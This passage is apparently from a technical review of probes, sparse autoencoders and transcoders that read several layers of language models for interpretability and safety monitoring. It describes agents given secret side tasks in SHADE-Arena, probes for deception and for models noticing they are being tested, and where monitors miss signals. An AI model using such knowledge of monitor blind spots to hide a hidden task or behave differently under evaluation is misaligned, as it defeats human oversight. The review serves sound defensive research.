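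Suresh and colleagues separated the effect of CLAP's attention from the effect of reading many layers by comparing CLAP on Llama-7B with a simpler probe. The simpler probe shrinks each layer's state, concatenates the results and applies a linear classifier. The first two columns of the table cover questions like those in training, and the last two cover questions about cities.

| Probe | Parameters | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA to cities | Natural Questions to cities |
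|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum over layers | 4,000 | 77.4 | 82.9 | 50.9 | 51.8 |
| Concatenation, 256 numbers per layer | 1 million | 82.6 | 86.9 | 56.8 | 54.4 |
| CLAP, two encoder layers | 1.1 million | 82.0 | 86.6 | 57.4 | 55.8 |

Concatenation beat CLAP by 0.6 points on familiar questions, and CLAP beat concatenation by 1.4 points on unfamiliar ones. Suresh and colleagues take the second result as evidence for attention over layers, but both differences are smaller than the spread between training runs, and every probe was close to guessing on the unfamiliar questions. Taking the maximum of each coordinate over the layers did much worse, so keeping the layers separate mattered far more than attending over them.

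Parameter counts are a poor guide to capacity here. Shrinking every layer's state with the same linear map and then applying a linear classifier is still a linear probe on the original concatenated states. Such a probe uses one direction per layer, and Llama-7B has 32 layers, so the directions always fit into 128 dimensions. A version with 128 numbers per layer and 528,000 parameters can therefore express the same rules as one with 4,096 numbers per layer and 16.9 million parameters. The smaller version scored 82.7 on TriviaQA and the larger scored 83.1.

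### Four probes on the same six layers

*Telling FIBS*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, compares four ways of combining layers in much larger models. The researchers trained the probes on up to about 153,000 conversations, labelled by whether the assistant, in its last reply, says something it has reason to believe is false. All four probes read the same six layers, spread from 30 to 90 per cent of the model's depth.

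LinearEnsemble and MLPEnsemble both average scores across layers, the first using linear probes and the second using small neural networks. Both leave out any layer whose probe has barely learned anything, but all six layers passed this test.

The other two probes combine the layers before they produce a score. EFC, short for early-fusion covariance, concatenates the six states at each token and projects them to 64 numbers. It then uses the mean and covariance of those numbers over the tokens. The axial probe is a small transformer with four blocks. Each block attends first over the tokens, backwards only, and then over the layers in both directions.

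One test, SHADE-Arena, gives an AI agent an ordinary job and, in half of the runs, secret instructions to do a second task the user didn't ask for. After each step, the researchers append a question about whether the agent did anything the user hadn't requested. They run the probe once with the answer "No" filled in and once with "Yes", and use the difference as the score.

The table shows the share of steps that each probe flagged after the hidden task began, at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. The parameter counts are for Kimi K3.

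| Probe | Tokens read | Parameters | Kimi K3 | Nemotron-3 Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinearEnsemble | One | 43,000 | 16.4% | 45.6% |
| MLPEnsemble | One | 11.0 million | 30.5% | 39.2% |
| EFC | Last user and assistant turns | 5.5 million | 64.5% | 29.1% |
| Axial | Last user and assistant turns | 8.1 million | 61.2% | 29.9% |

The probes that combine layers early were far better on Kimi K3, but averaging six linear probes worked best on Nemotron-3 Ultra. On Qwen3.5-397B, EFC caught 73.0 per cent of the steps, the axial probe 50.3 and MLPEnsemble 21.8. Parameter count can't explain these results, since MLPEnsemble has about twice as many parameters as EFC on every model.

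The gap on Kimi K3 also appeared in BashArena, a second test of the same kind, where the axial and EFC probes had AUROCs of 0.97 to 0.99 and the two ensembles had AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.85. The researchers checked whether the cause was Kimi K3's conversation format, which keeps the agent's earlier reasoning. When they also kept earlier reasoning in the Nemotron-3 models' conversations, the axial and EFC probes gained no advantage over the ensembles.

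Another possible explanation is Kimi K3's architecture, which uses block attention residuals. If the researchers recorded only the current block's partial sum, a single state would lack all the earlier blocks' outputs, so combining several depths would help probes more. Repeating the comparison with the full sum of all blocks could test this.

A larger problem is that the ensembles read only one token, while EFC and the axial probe read two whole turns. The advantage of EFC and the axial probe could come from the extra tokens, from how they combine layers, or from both. All four probes read six layers, so the comparison doesn't measure how much a probe gains from reading six instead of one.

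The scores on held-out conversations from the training collection are also hard to compare, because the figures for the ensembles are averages over the six separate probes. The combined detectors may well score higher. On Qwen3.5-397B, the axial probe had an AUROC of 0.998 and EFC had 0.997, while the averages were 0.925 for LinearEnsemble and 0.956 for MLPEnsemble.

### Probes that read one layer

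In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind instead trained probes on a single layer from the middle of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They focused on how to combine information across tokens. Their main difficulty was that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones.

Averaging over tokens dilutes a signal just as averaging over layers does, but to a greater degree. A harmful passage of 10 tokens in a prompt of 10,000 gets only a thousandth of the weight in the mean. Attention over tokens can help, but Kramár and colleagues found that attention probes raised too many false alarms on long prompts. Their MultiMax probe instead takes the highest token score for each of several learned directions and adds these scores together. Another design averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps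 the highest average.

The best of these single-layer probes were about as accurate as prompting Gemini 2.5 Flash or Pro to classify the request, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Google drew on this work for the probes it then deployed. One layer can therefore be enough for a useful monitor, though more layers might improve it.

In another study, the choice of layer mattered much less than what the probe was trained on. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026, *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*) trained 2,000 linear probes to detect deception in Gemma 2 9B. Each probe learned to tell whether the model had been instructed to be honest or deceptive while it processed the same factual statements. They varied the instruction pair, the set of facts, the tokens and the layer, and measured how much of the variation in AUROC each factor explained.

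| Factor | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Pair of instructions | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Set of facts | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Tokens | 0.6% | 0.3% |

These shares depend on the options the researchers tried. On Gemma they compared only layers 20, 25 and 31 of 42, none of them from the early part of the model. The instructions varied much more widely. The paper describes 57 new pairs, including seven controls about behaviour that isn't deceptive, and there is little reason to expect a probe trained on a control to detect deception. If the researchers had included layer 2, or left out the controls, the layer's share would probably have been larger.

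Shares of variance also exaggerate the contrast, because variance is squared. Although the ratio of 70.6 to 2.7 is about 26, changing the instructions moved AUROC only about five times as much as changing the layer. A team with limited time would still do better to improve its training examples than to compare these three layers. Each probe read only one layer, so the study doesn't test whether combining layers helps.

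### Controls that would separate the explanations

The simplest useful control for the probes in *Telling FIBS* would be to train the axial probe on each combination of one or six layers and one or many tokens. Comparing one layer with six on the same tokens would show what the additional layers contribute.

Even then, the six-layer probe would have more inputs. To test whether this alone helps, researchers could replace each layer's real state with a prediction from the best single layer's state, using a linear map fitted on unlabeled text. A probe trained on these predictions would have as many inputs and weights as before, but no information beyond what the best layer contains. Any advantage it still had over a single-layer probe would come from capacity or easier fitting, while the part that disappeared would have come from the other layers.

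This control suits residual streams because a linear map can predict neighbouring states so accurately that the substitutes would closely resemble the real ones. It also works for nonlinear probes, such as CLAP and the axial probe, because they could still compute complicated functions of the best layer.

If the other layers do contribute, the errors they correct can help show whether they repeat the same signal with different noise or add something new. Suppose adding layer 10 to a probe on layer 20 catches many more harmful requests written in code but hardly changes the results for ordinary prose. Layer 10 then probably contains information about those requests that layer 20 lacks. If the corrected errors are instead borderline cases of every kind, the improvement more likely comes from averaging out noise.

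Comparing concatenation with score averaging on the same layers and tokens gives further evidence. If concatenation is clearly better, the layers must differ in a way that a probe can use. If it is worse, the reason may be that the longer input is harder to fit, so researchers should repeat the comparison with more data before deciding that the layers have nothing to add.

For the hallucination signal, the evidence suggests that combining layers gives repeated readings of the same information. A more flexible probe on one layer didn't help, averaging a few neighbouring layers helped slightly, and adding more layers brought no further gain. Anthropic's probe, however, did best with every layer, which makes it more plausible that it uses information only some layers contain. Running the substitution control at the same threshold of 0.1 per cent would show how much of the probe's advantage depends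 on that information.

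## Feature dictionaries shared across layers

Probes can find only properties that somebody has labelled, so researchers often use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to look for properties that nobody has listed in advance. An SAE rebuilds each state from a few learned directions, called features. The encoder calculates how active each feature is, and the decoder adds up the active ones. Training penalises errors in the rebuilt state and limits how many features can be active. Pythia-410M has a residual stream 1,024 numbers wide, and an SAE for it might have 65,536 features with 32 active at a time. Many features respond to something a person can recognise, such as negative words or the names of US states.

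Most SAEs cover a single layer. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that every layer's dictionary can then relearn a feature that persists through the residual stream. A shared dictionary can list that feature once, but it may also merge things that differ between layers.

### One autoencoder for every layer

Lawson and colleagues expected each feature in their all-layer SAE to switch on at some layer and stay active afterwards. To test this, they calculated how a feature's activation for one token was distributed over the layers:

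$$P(l \mid t, j) = \frac{z_j(h_{t,l})}{\sum_k z_j(h_{t,k})},$$

where $z_j(h_{t,l})$ is the activation of feature $j$ on the state of token $t$ after layer $l$. The variance of this distribution is zero if the feature is active at only one layer, and it grows as the activity spreads over depth.

Over 10 million tokens, the variance in the layer at which an average feature was active was 54 to 88 per cent of the variance for all features together, so a typical feature was active at many depths across different tokens. For a single token, the variance was only about 1 to 10 per cent of the feature's variance over all tokens. In a 24-layer model with evenly spread activity, that is roughly the variance of a feature equally active at two to seven neighbouring layers. These are averages, and on an example prompt many features were active at just one layer.

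The same feature might therefore be active briefly at layer 5 for one token and at layer 15 for another. This is evidence against the idea that the stream carries most features unchanged from the layer that writes them to the last layer. But the information may still be there, because the dictionary keeps only the 32 strongest features of each state. A direction can stay in the stream and still fall out of the top 32 when later layers write something larger.

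Lawson and colleagues also checked whether some concepts change direction between layers and are then represented by a second feature. They compared the directions of all pairs of features and found few that were close. This is evidence against large numbers of slightly rotated copies, but it can't rule out concepts that move to an unrelated direction.

They also corrected for drift by passing each state through its tuned lens translation before encoding it. For a single token, features then spread over somewhat more layers, so drift probably explains part of the short lifetimes. But over many tokens, the variance share fell to between 37 and 41 per cent, which means each feature became more specific to a certain depth. The overall pattern stayed the same. The translations may not be the ideal correction, because they are trained to align only what helps predict the final output.

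Features in larger models were more spread out across layers when measured by variance, which is consistent with the greater similarity between neighbouring layers' states in those models. The entropy of the distribution also rose slightly with model size, but the number of layers at which a feature was active on at least 0.1 per cent of tokens showed no clear trend. The measures can disagree because variance depends on the distance between layers, so a feature active at layers 0 and 5 has a higher variance than one active at layers 2, 3 and 4.

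The dictionary also leaves out information the model uses. Replacing a layer's state with the dictionary's reconstruction raised the next-token loss by 0.40 to 0.57 in the Pythia models and by 1.48 in Gemma 2 2B.

### Crosscoders

Lawson and colleagues had first tried concatenating the states of all layers, but they gave this up because a single set of activations then describes every layer, and nobody can plot how a feature rises and falls with depth. Crosscoders accept that loss in exchange for fewer duplicates. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, gave every feature its own encoder and decoder direction at each layer:

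$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_l W^{l}_{\text{enc}} h_l + b\Big), \qquad \hat h_l = W^{l}_{\text{dec}}\, z + c_l.$$

A feature is defined by the set of inputs on which it is active, so its direction can change from layer to layer while it remains the same feature. Suppose two features are present at five successive layers, and the model combines them into a third that is present at the last three of those layers. Training one SAE per layer would require 5 + 5 + 3 = 13 features in total, while an ideal crosscoder would need three.

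A feature's decoder norm at a layer, which is the length of its decoder vector there, indicates how much the feature contributes to that layer's state. In an 18-layer model, most features peaked at one layer and faded on either side, some abruptly and many so gradually that they had substantial norms at most layers. The directions of their decoder vectors were much more stable across layers than chance but still drifted considerably, even where the norms stayed high. Lindsey and colleagues infer that residual connections are not simply passing these features along.

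For a given total number of features, the crosscoder had a much lower loss than 18 separate SAEs, so the layers share a lot of structure. However, at large compute budgets, the crosscoder needed about twice as much computation as the SAEs to reach the same loss.

Decoder norms show where a feature writes, but its activation may come from somewhere else. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, measured both sides with the same ratio,

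$$\text{coherence} = \frac{\sum_l S_l}{\max_l S_l},$$

which runs from 1, if everything depends on a single layer, to the number of layers, if all contribute equally. With decoder norms as $S_l$, the average for a crosscoder on eight layers of Pythia-410M was above 7. When $S_l$ was instead the relative change in a feature's activation after hiding layer $l$ from the encoder, the average was about 2.

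Demou and colleagues interpret the gap as a failure to learn features that span layers. Redundancy is a milder possible explanation for part of the gap. If a feature has the same strength at all eight layers, an encoder that reads only one of them can still compute the right activation, which is enough to reconstruct the feature at the other seven. Low coherence in the encoder is then weak evidence of where the model holds the feature.

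However, on classification tasks that use individual features, the crosscoders scored 13 to 18 F1 points below per-layer SAEs in three of four models (F1 combines precision and recall into a score out of 100). The paper's remedy is to tie each feature's directions at different layers together through shared factors and to randomly hide layers during training.

| Dictionary | GPT-2 Small | Pythia-410M | Pythia-1.4B | Gemma 2 2B |
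|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-layer SAEs | 65.7 | 65.0 | 64.6 | 64.8 |
| Standard crosscoder | 67.6 | 47.4 | 47.0 | 51.2 |
| Shared factors | 78.3 | 74.3 | 78.4 | 81.9 |
| Shared factors and hidden layers | 73.5 | 68.1 | 71.2 | 73.0 |

Combining both parts roughly doubled the coherence of activations, and neither part did so alone. Shared factors alone gave the best F1 in every model, so the improvement in classification didn't come from making features depend on more layers. Each figure comes from one training run.

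Even an ideal crosscoder gives each feature only one activation per token, so the feature's strengths at different layers can only scale together. Suppose a feature usually has strength (1, 1, 1, 1) at four layers, but on some inputs the third layer erases it, leaving (1, 1, 0, 0). The closest fit with a single activation is 0.5 at every layer, which makes the feature look weak throughout. A second feature could represent the erasure, but then a monitor would have to read both to determine what happened. Lawson and colleagues found that a feature's depth varies from token to token, which suggests that this limitation could matter in practice.

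### Cross-layer transcoders

A crosscoder that reads all layers uses late states to explain early ones, so it can't show how a model computes anything step by step. Transcoders are better suited to showing those steps. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) defines a transcoder as a network that reads the input of an MLP sublayer and predicts the sublayer's output from a few active features. Researchers can replace the MLP with the transcoder and trace how features at one layer activate features at the next.

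With a separate transcoder for each layer, duplicates return. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe Anthropic's alternative, the cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. If $x_l$ is the stream as it enters the MLP of layer $l$, and $m_l$ is the MLP's output, then

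$$z_l = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W^l_{\text{enc}} x_l), \qquad \hat m_l = \sum_{k \le l} W^{k \to l}_{\text{dec}}\, z_k.$$

JumpReLU keeps values above a threshold and sets the rest to zero. Training minimises the squared error in all the predicted outputs plus a sparsity penalty on active features.

The benefit is clearest when a model strengthens the same feature at one layer after another. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders gave a path of seven features that all represented Copenhagen. The cross-layer transcoder replaced them with features at layer 1. In the resulting graph of influences between features, the average path length from input to output was 2.3, compared with 3.7 for per-layer transcoders.

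Shorter paths also leave fewer places for errors to enter. In another example, 61 per cent of the influence on the output could be traced back to the input tokens through cross-layer features, compared with 37 per cent for per-layer transcoders. The rest came from error terms, which represent what the transcoders failed to predict. A score that gives partial credit for incomplete paths was nearly the same for both (0.80 against 0.78).

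Merging duplicates still leaves some unimportant features. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) found that deleting single features of a cross-layer transcoder usually had no effect. On average, only about 185 features in Gemma-2-2B and 255 in Llama-3.2-1B changed the result.

### A two-step circuit rewritten as one step

A cross-layer feature can correctly represent something that several layers write in parallel. But it can also write the final result of a computation directly, skipping an intermediate result that the model depends on. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this skipping in a small network whose true steps are known because it was built by hand.

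The network computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is +1 or −1 and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. Its first layer has four neurons:

$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1).$$

If $a$ is 1 and $b$ is −1, then $e$ is 1. If they are the other way round, $f$ is 1, and if they are equal, both are 0. So $e+f$ gives the first XOR and $g+h$ the second. The second layer has a single neuron,

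$$i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1),$$

which is 1 only if both XORs are true. All nine values have their own directions in the stream.

A per-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs recovered both steps, and its second-layer features read only $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$. A cross-layer transcoder trained on the same inputs rebuilt every output perfectly without activating any second-layer features. It learned eight first-layer features that work as a lookup table. Four of them each detect one of the four input combinations that make the whole expression true, and write the intermediate and final results at once.

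The shortcut to the final result can be written by hand as

$$\begin{aligned} i' = {}& \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b+c-d-3) + \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b+d-c-3) \\ &+ \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a+c-d-3) + \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a+d-c-3). \end{aligned}$$

It matches the network on all 16 inputs, but interventions and unfamiliar inputs expose the difference.

| Case | First XOR, $e+f$ | Second XOR, $g+h$ | Network, $i$ | Shortcut, $i'$ |
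|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input (1, −1, 1, −1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Input (1, −1, 1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Input (1, −1, 1, −1), with $e$ set to 0 after layer 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Input (1.5, −1.5, 1, 1) | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The third case matters most because the network's answer depends on $e$, while the shortcut computes the answer directly from the inputs. Someone who trusted the transcoder would therefore expect the deletion to be harmless.

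The sparsity penalty can reward such rewrites. In Anthropic's version, it is

$$\lambda \sum_l \sum_j \tanh\!\big(c\,\|W^l_{\text{dec},j}\|\, z_{l,j}\big),$$

where $\|W^l_{\text{dec},j}\|$ is the length of all the feature's decoder vectors joined end to end. Nine decoder vectors of length 1 have a joint length of only 3. A feature that writes to nine layers therefore costs at most three times as much as one that writes to a single layer, whereas nine separate features would cost nine times as much. And because tanh levels off at 1, a strongly active feature can write to further layers almost for free.

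In the toy problem, the faithful circuit has 1.25 active features per input on average. A lookup table with one feature for each of the 12 inputs that make at least one XOR true would have only 0.75, provided the transcoder can add a constant to its output. But the trained transcoder that the researchers analyse in detail had about two active features per input, which makes it less sparse than the faithful circuit by that count. Sparsity alone therefore doesn't explain why training produced it.

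### Evidence from language models

The researchers trained cross-layer and per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small under matched conditions. The cross-layer version often had more than three times as many active features at the first layer as at later ones, while the per-layer version had similar numbers at every layer. This fits the idea that early features take over the work of later ones. The same pattern would also appear if many features really did form early and persist, so it doesn't by itself show that the transcoder skipped any steps.

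In Gemma-2-2B, nearly all of the influence on the top prediction came from cross-layer features in the first two layers, while the influence of per-layer features grew steadily with depth. This comparison is weaker because it used existing transcoders from different developers, so training differences could explain some of the contrast.

In one case study, Gemma-2-2B had memorised the MIT software licence and predicted "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". The per-layer transcoders contained a group of features for lists of present-tense verbs, which were active on 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and on none of 20 controls. Suppressing these features changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling", and similar interventions worked on an invented licence. The researchers found no counterpart to these features in the cross-layer graph, which suggested that the model was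 purely recalling the word from the early tokens.

The verb features affect the model's output on text it can't have memorised, so the cross-layer graph probably omits something real. The researchers acknowledge that they can't be certain, since nobody knows the true circuit and the intermediate step could be an artifact of the per-layer transcoders.

One reader of the work asked whether the missing step matters if a single layer can solve the toy problem. The researchers answered that a transcoder is meant to explain how the original model solved it. Another reader cared about unfaithful circuits only when they lead to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs. The researchers consider faithfulness a stronger requirement, because two multiplication methods can give the same answer for every pair of numbers and still take different steps. Wrong predictions about interventions also matter for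 monitoring, since people may use the circuit to decide what to watch or switch off.

A third objection was that the case study might show only that one transcoder missed one feature. The toy result and the penalty argument give reasons to expect more omissions like this, but how often they occur in large models is still unknown.

### Anthropic's stated limitations

Lindsey and colleagues warned in 2024 that the causal account from such dictionaries would probably differ from the model's actual mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues repeat the warning with the Copenhagen example. The per-layer graph showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other over several layers. The cross-layer graph can't show this, so if the reinforcement also happens in the model, the cross-layer account is unfaithful. They add that even a transcoder with no error on its training data might have learned a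 different function from the model's, which would fail on other inputs.

The researchers therefore tested their graphs by changing features and comparing the effects with those in the original model. The two sets of effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but the discrepancies grew substantially over further layers. For pairs of features, the predicted influence of the earlier feature on the later one had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of deleting the earlier one. In the case studies, they usually changed several features at once and chose the layer that gave the largest effect, so those checks are coarse.

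The method also holds attention patterns fixed, so a graph can show that information moved from one token to another but not why the model attended there. On some prompts, working out where to attend is the main part of the computation.

These limits affect attempts to explain monitors. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) uses cross-layer transcoders to trace which features raise a probe's score. In Gemma-2-2B, deleting the features that mattered only for a toxicity probe lowered the probe's average score from 102.5 to 41.3 without changing the next token. This is good evidence that the features contribute to the signal. How the model produced them is less certain, because the traced graph may have left out intermediate steps.

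### Per-layer transcoders and possible remedies

Agreement with per-layer transcoders does not prove faithfulness either. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) trains a transcoder to imitate a layer that takes the absolute value of each input separately. When a single repeated input, with ones in its first three places, made up 5 per cent of the training data, the transcoder learned a feature for that whole input. Activating one feature is sparser than activating three, but the original layer has no such feature. Still, a per-layer transcoder has to match the model after every layer, which limits how far its steps can diverge from the model's.

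Olah suggests comparing Jacobians, which list how much a small change in each input alters each output. In the absolute-value layer, changing the first input affects only the first output, while the memorised feature makes that change affect the second and third outputs as well. Penalising the mismatch removed the feature. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) applied a similar comparison to six per-layer transcoders for Gemma 3 models. At late layers, the transcoders' agreement with the model's Jacobian was 0.1 to 0.2 lower than that of a baseline that keeps only some of the MLP's own neurons.

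Output accuracy doesn't show which kind of transcoder is more faithful. In an image model, *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that the two kinds performed very similarly when they replaced the MLPs. The more direct test is to block what one layer passes to another, as in the third case of the toy table, and check whether the behaviour persists.

One proposal from the toy model work is to sum the decoder norms of separate layers in the penalty, as Lindsey and colleagues did for crosscoders. A feature that writes to nine layers would then have nine times the penalty of one that writes to a single layer, before the tanh is applied. One person who tried this on Qwen 3 reported little change in how active features were spread over the layers. Another proposal is to let each feature write only to nearby layers. In an 80-layer model, a limit of five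 layers would require about 400 sets of decoder weights instead of 3,240, but steps within those five layers could still be hidden.

*ReSAE* (Poduval, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) reduces duplication while keeping a separate dictionary for each layer. It fits a linear map from each selected layer's state to the next selected layer's, then trains the later layer's SAE only on what the map fails to predict. In Pythia-1.4B, the resulting features were less redundant than those of ordinary SAEs, but they recovered less of the states' variance (78 to 86 per cent, against 82 to 90). The model still predicted text better with ReSAE's reconstructions when they replaced the states at four layers, provided each SAE had received the original state. When errors from earlier replacements carried forward, ordinary SAEs did better with very few active features, and ReSAE did better with 160 or more. These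 dictionaries highlight what changes between layers, but they can miss a new result that a layer computes linearly from what was already in the stream.

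## Signals that exist only in some layers

A shared dictionary can leave out an intermediate step, and so can a record that keeps only one layer or an average of several. How much a monitor misses as a result depends on how real models carry information across layers. Measurements of this can be hard to compare because a signal can weaken along one direction while a probe trained on a later layer can still detect it. A signal can also stay readable long after the last layer that uses it.

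### A signal that switches on a lookup

In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) gave the 36-layer Qwen3-4B a list of sentences with arbitrary labels, such as "foo" for one class and "bar" for the other, followed by a new sentence and an arrow. The model has to work out from the examples which label fits the new sentence. Attention heads in the upper layers, which Gao and Gao call readers, attend to earlier labels whose sentences belong to the same class as the new one, and copy them. These heads do this mainly when some label has already appeared twice. Otherwise they put most of their attention on the first token and copy nothing useful.

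One direction in the residual stream helps control this switch. At layer 23, the projection onto this direction is about +18 for prompts with repeated labels and about −21 for the same prompts with four different labels. In a trace of one twelve-example prompt, the projection at the last arrow rose from +2.5 at layer 18 to +12.3 at layer 23, then fell after the readers had used it.

The model uses this direction. Gao and Gao added it at its natural strength to prompts without repeated labels. In three strong readers, the ratio of attention on the first token to attention on a matching label fell by a factor of 6 to 38. A random direction of the same length changed the ratio by a factor of at most about 1.2. However, when they removed the direction only from the inputs of twenty readers, they undid just a quarter to a third of its effect on the answer, so much of that effect doesn't pass through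 those readers.

The rise and fall is weaker evidence that the information disappears. The trace covers one prompt, so part of the curve may be drift that all prompts share. Gao and Gao also fitted the direction in four sizes of Qwen3, and it perfectly separated held-out prompts with repeated labels from those without at every layer in the upper half of each model. So a probe trained on a late layer could probably still detect the repetition, though one that kept using layer 23's direction would get a weaker reading.

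The same circuit shows how briefly a model can need a piece of information. Two heads, in layers 22 and 23, write a code for the class of the new sentence. When the researchers replaced these heads' outputs with those from a prompt whose last sentence belonged to the other class, the model's preference for the correct label fell by 0.53 nats (differences in natural log probability). The preference fell by 0.14 when they also held the attention queries of layers 24 to 29 at their original values, and by 0.04 when they held those of layers 24 to 35. Nearly all of the code's effect passes through the attention queries of the layers directly above it.

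In Llama-3.2-3B, the class stored at each label also matters mostly in the middle layers. Gao and Gao changed the class of one example and transplanted what later tokens could read at the label positions, one group of seven layers at a time. The answer shifted by 0.15 nats for each of the two middle groups, compared with 0.02 for the first group and 0.04 for the last. These figures show when the model reads the class, which may stay readable for longer.

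### A write that later heads erase

Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, followed one attention head's output through GELU-4L, a four-layer model with a stream 512 numbers wide. They measured how much of a write $w$ was still present in a state $h$ with the projection ratio

$$\mathrm{PR}(h, w) = \frac{h \cdot w}{\|w\|^2}.$$

The ratio measures how much of a head's output remains in the residual stream along that output's direction, from 1 if all of it is present to 0 if none is. Over 300 text samples, the ratio for one head in the first layer stayed near 1 until the end of the second layer. Six of the eight heads in the third layer then wrote in the opposite direction and removed about 91 per cent of that head's output.

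The researchers tested whether those heads were responding to the earlier write by subtracting it from what the heads copy. This raised the ratio after the third layer's attention from 0.12 to 0.91, so most of the removal was a response to the write itself. If the noise stayed the same, a drop to 0.12 would lower the signal-to-noise ratio of a probe along that direction from, for example, 5 to 0.6, and its AUROC from 0.9998 to 0.66.

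Janiak and colleagues did not establish what the model uses the head's output for before erasing it, but they showed that the output can mislead researchers. Direct logit attribution, a common method, multiplies a component's output by the output matrix to estimate its effect on the prediction. For the prompt "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", this estimate showed the head favouring "bottom" over "top". The estimate hardly changed when they gave the head unrelated text as input, so the apparent contribution had little to do with the prompt. Later heads also mostly cancelled it. A monitor that reads an early layer could similarly flag something that never affects the output.

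*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) gives one theoretical reason for a network to erase intermediate values from the residual stream. It studies transformers that run the same layers repeatedly. Leftover values could interfere with the next pass, so its constructions reset them to zero. Ordinary transformers don't reuse their layers and may have less need for this. Patrawala and colleagues found opposing updates between neighbouring layers, which suggests that partial removal is common in larger models as well, but they didn't track individual writes to the end of the network.

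### Signals that a monitor might need

Detecting security flaws in code is one practical case. *SAGE* (Shan, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reads the state of the last token after the code. At each layer, it compares the mean state over all code samples with the difference between the mean states for vulnerable and safe code. In deep layers, the difference drops below 5 per cent of the size of the overall mean. SAGE therefore trains a sparse autoencoder and a classifier on each layer and selects an intermediate layer where the two classes separate best.

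A signal can be easy to read even when it is small relative to the mean state. Suppose the mean state has length 100, the two classes differ by 4, and samples within each class have a standard deviation of 1 along that difference. The ratio is 4 per cent, but a linear probe has a signal-to-noise ratio of 4 and an AUROC of 0.998, because it can subtract the common mean. The variation between samples matters more than the length of the mean, which a few massive activations can inflate.

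Shan and colleagues report that SAGE improved a 7-billion-parameter model's score on unfamiliar data by up to 318 per cent. The score is the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect classification, so the baseline must have been below 0.24. The gain comes from the choice of layer together with a dictionary trained on vulnerability labels. The paper calls its account of the signal descriptive, not causal, so the evidence shows that the vulnerability can be decoded without establishing that the model uses the signal.

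Errors in earlier reasoning seem to leave a more persistent trace. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) built 1,400 multi-step arithmetic conversations and put a wrong intermediate answer into 900 of them. They trained linear probes on every layer of five model variants to detect the wrong answer. In all five, the probe on the best layer had an AUROC above 0.98. The best layer was 39 per cent of the way up in Llama-3.2-3B and 64 per cent in Qwen3-4B. These two models are almost the same size and come from different families, though the paper relates the best layer's position to model size.

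The depth profile is less sharp than those two numbers suggest. At the last token, AUROC was exactly 0.5 at the embedding and rose by about 0.4 in the first layer, so a probe on layer 1 would already reach about 0.9. The remaining increase comes from the later layers up to the peak.

The same probes were close to chance at predicting whether the final answer would be wrong. Goel and colleagues present this as a gap between what a model represents and what it does. They tested the error-detecting probe on this second task without retraining it, so another direction in the same states might predict failure better. The models' stated confidence did not help predict failure, since it collapsed to two values with indistinguishable error rates. They did not remove the probe's direction to test whether the model relies on it.

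Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, trained probes to predict correctness from intermediate activations of an 8-billion-parameter forecasting model. The probes' probabilities were substantially better calibrated than the confidence the model stated. When influential articles were removed from the prompts, changes in the probe's output had a rank correlation of 0.57 with changes in the forecasts, compared with 0.22 for changes in the written reasoning. Removing an article can change the probe's score and the forecast separately, so this doesn't show that the model bases its forecast on the direction the probe reads.

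### Profiles that depend on the token

Some models detect when somebody is testing them, which makes the results of safety tests harder to trust. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) looked for this in six models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. At each layer, they computed a direction from 16 pairs of prompts, where one prompt in each pair mentioned a real user and the other an AI evaluator. They then scored the last token of ordinary user requests and of questions from an honesty benchmark.

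Every model had at least one layer with an AUROC above 0.7, but the depth of the useful layers varied widely. In Nemotron-49B, AUROC at the last token was about 0.8 in the earliest layers and near chance in all later ones. Averaging over tokens instead separated the two groups in the middle layers too, so those layers still contained the information, but it was no longer readable along that direction at the last token.

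In the Olmo models, AUROC fell below 0.5 at several layers, which means the direction ranked tests and ordinary requests the wrong way round. If these scores were averaged over all layers, some layers would cancel out others.

The early peak in Nemotron may come from how the prompts end. In the first few layers, the last token's state contains little more than that token and its nearby context, and benchmark questions may end differently from ordinary requests. Testing with benchmark questions that end like ordinary requests would show how much of the 0.8 comes from wording.

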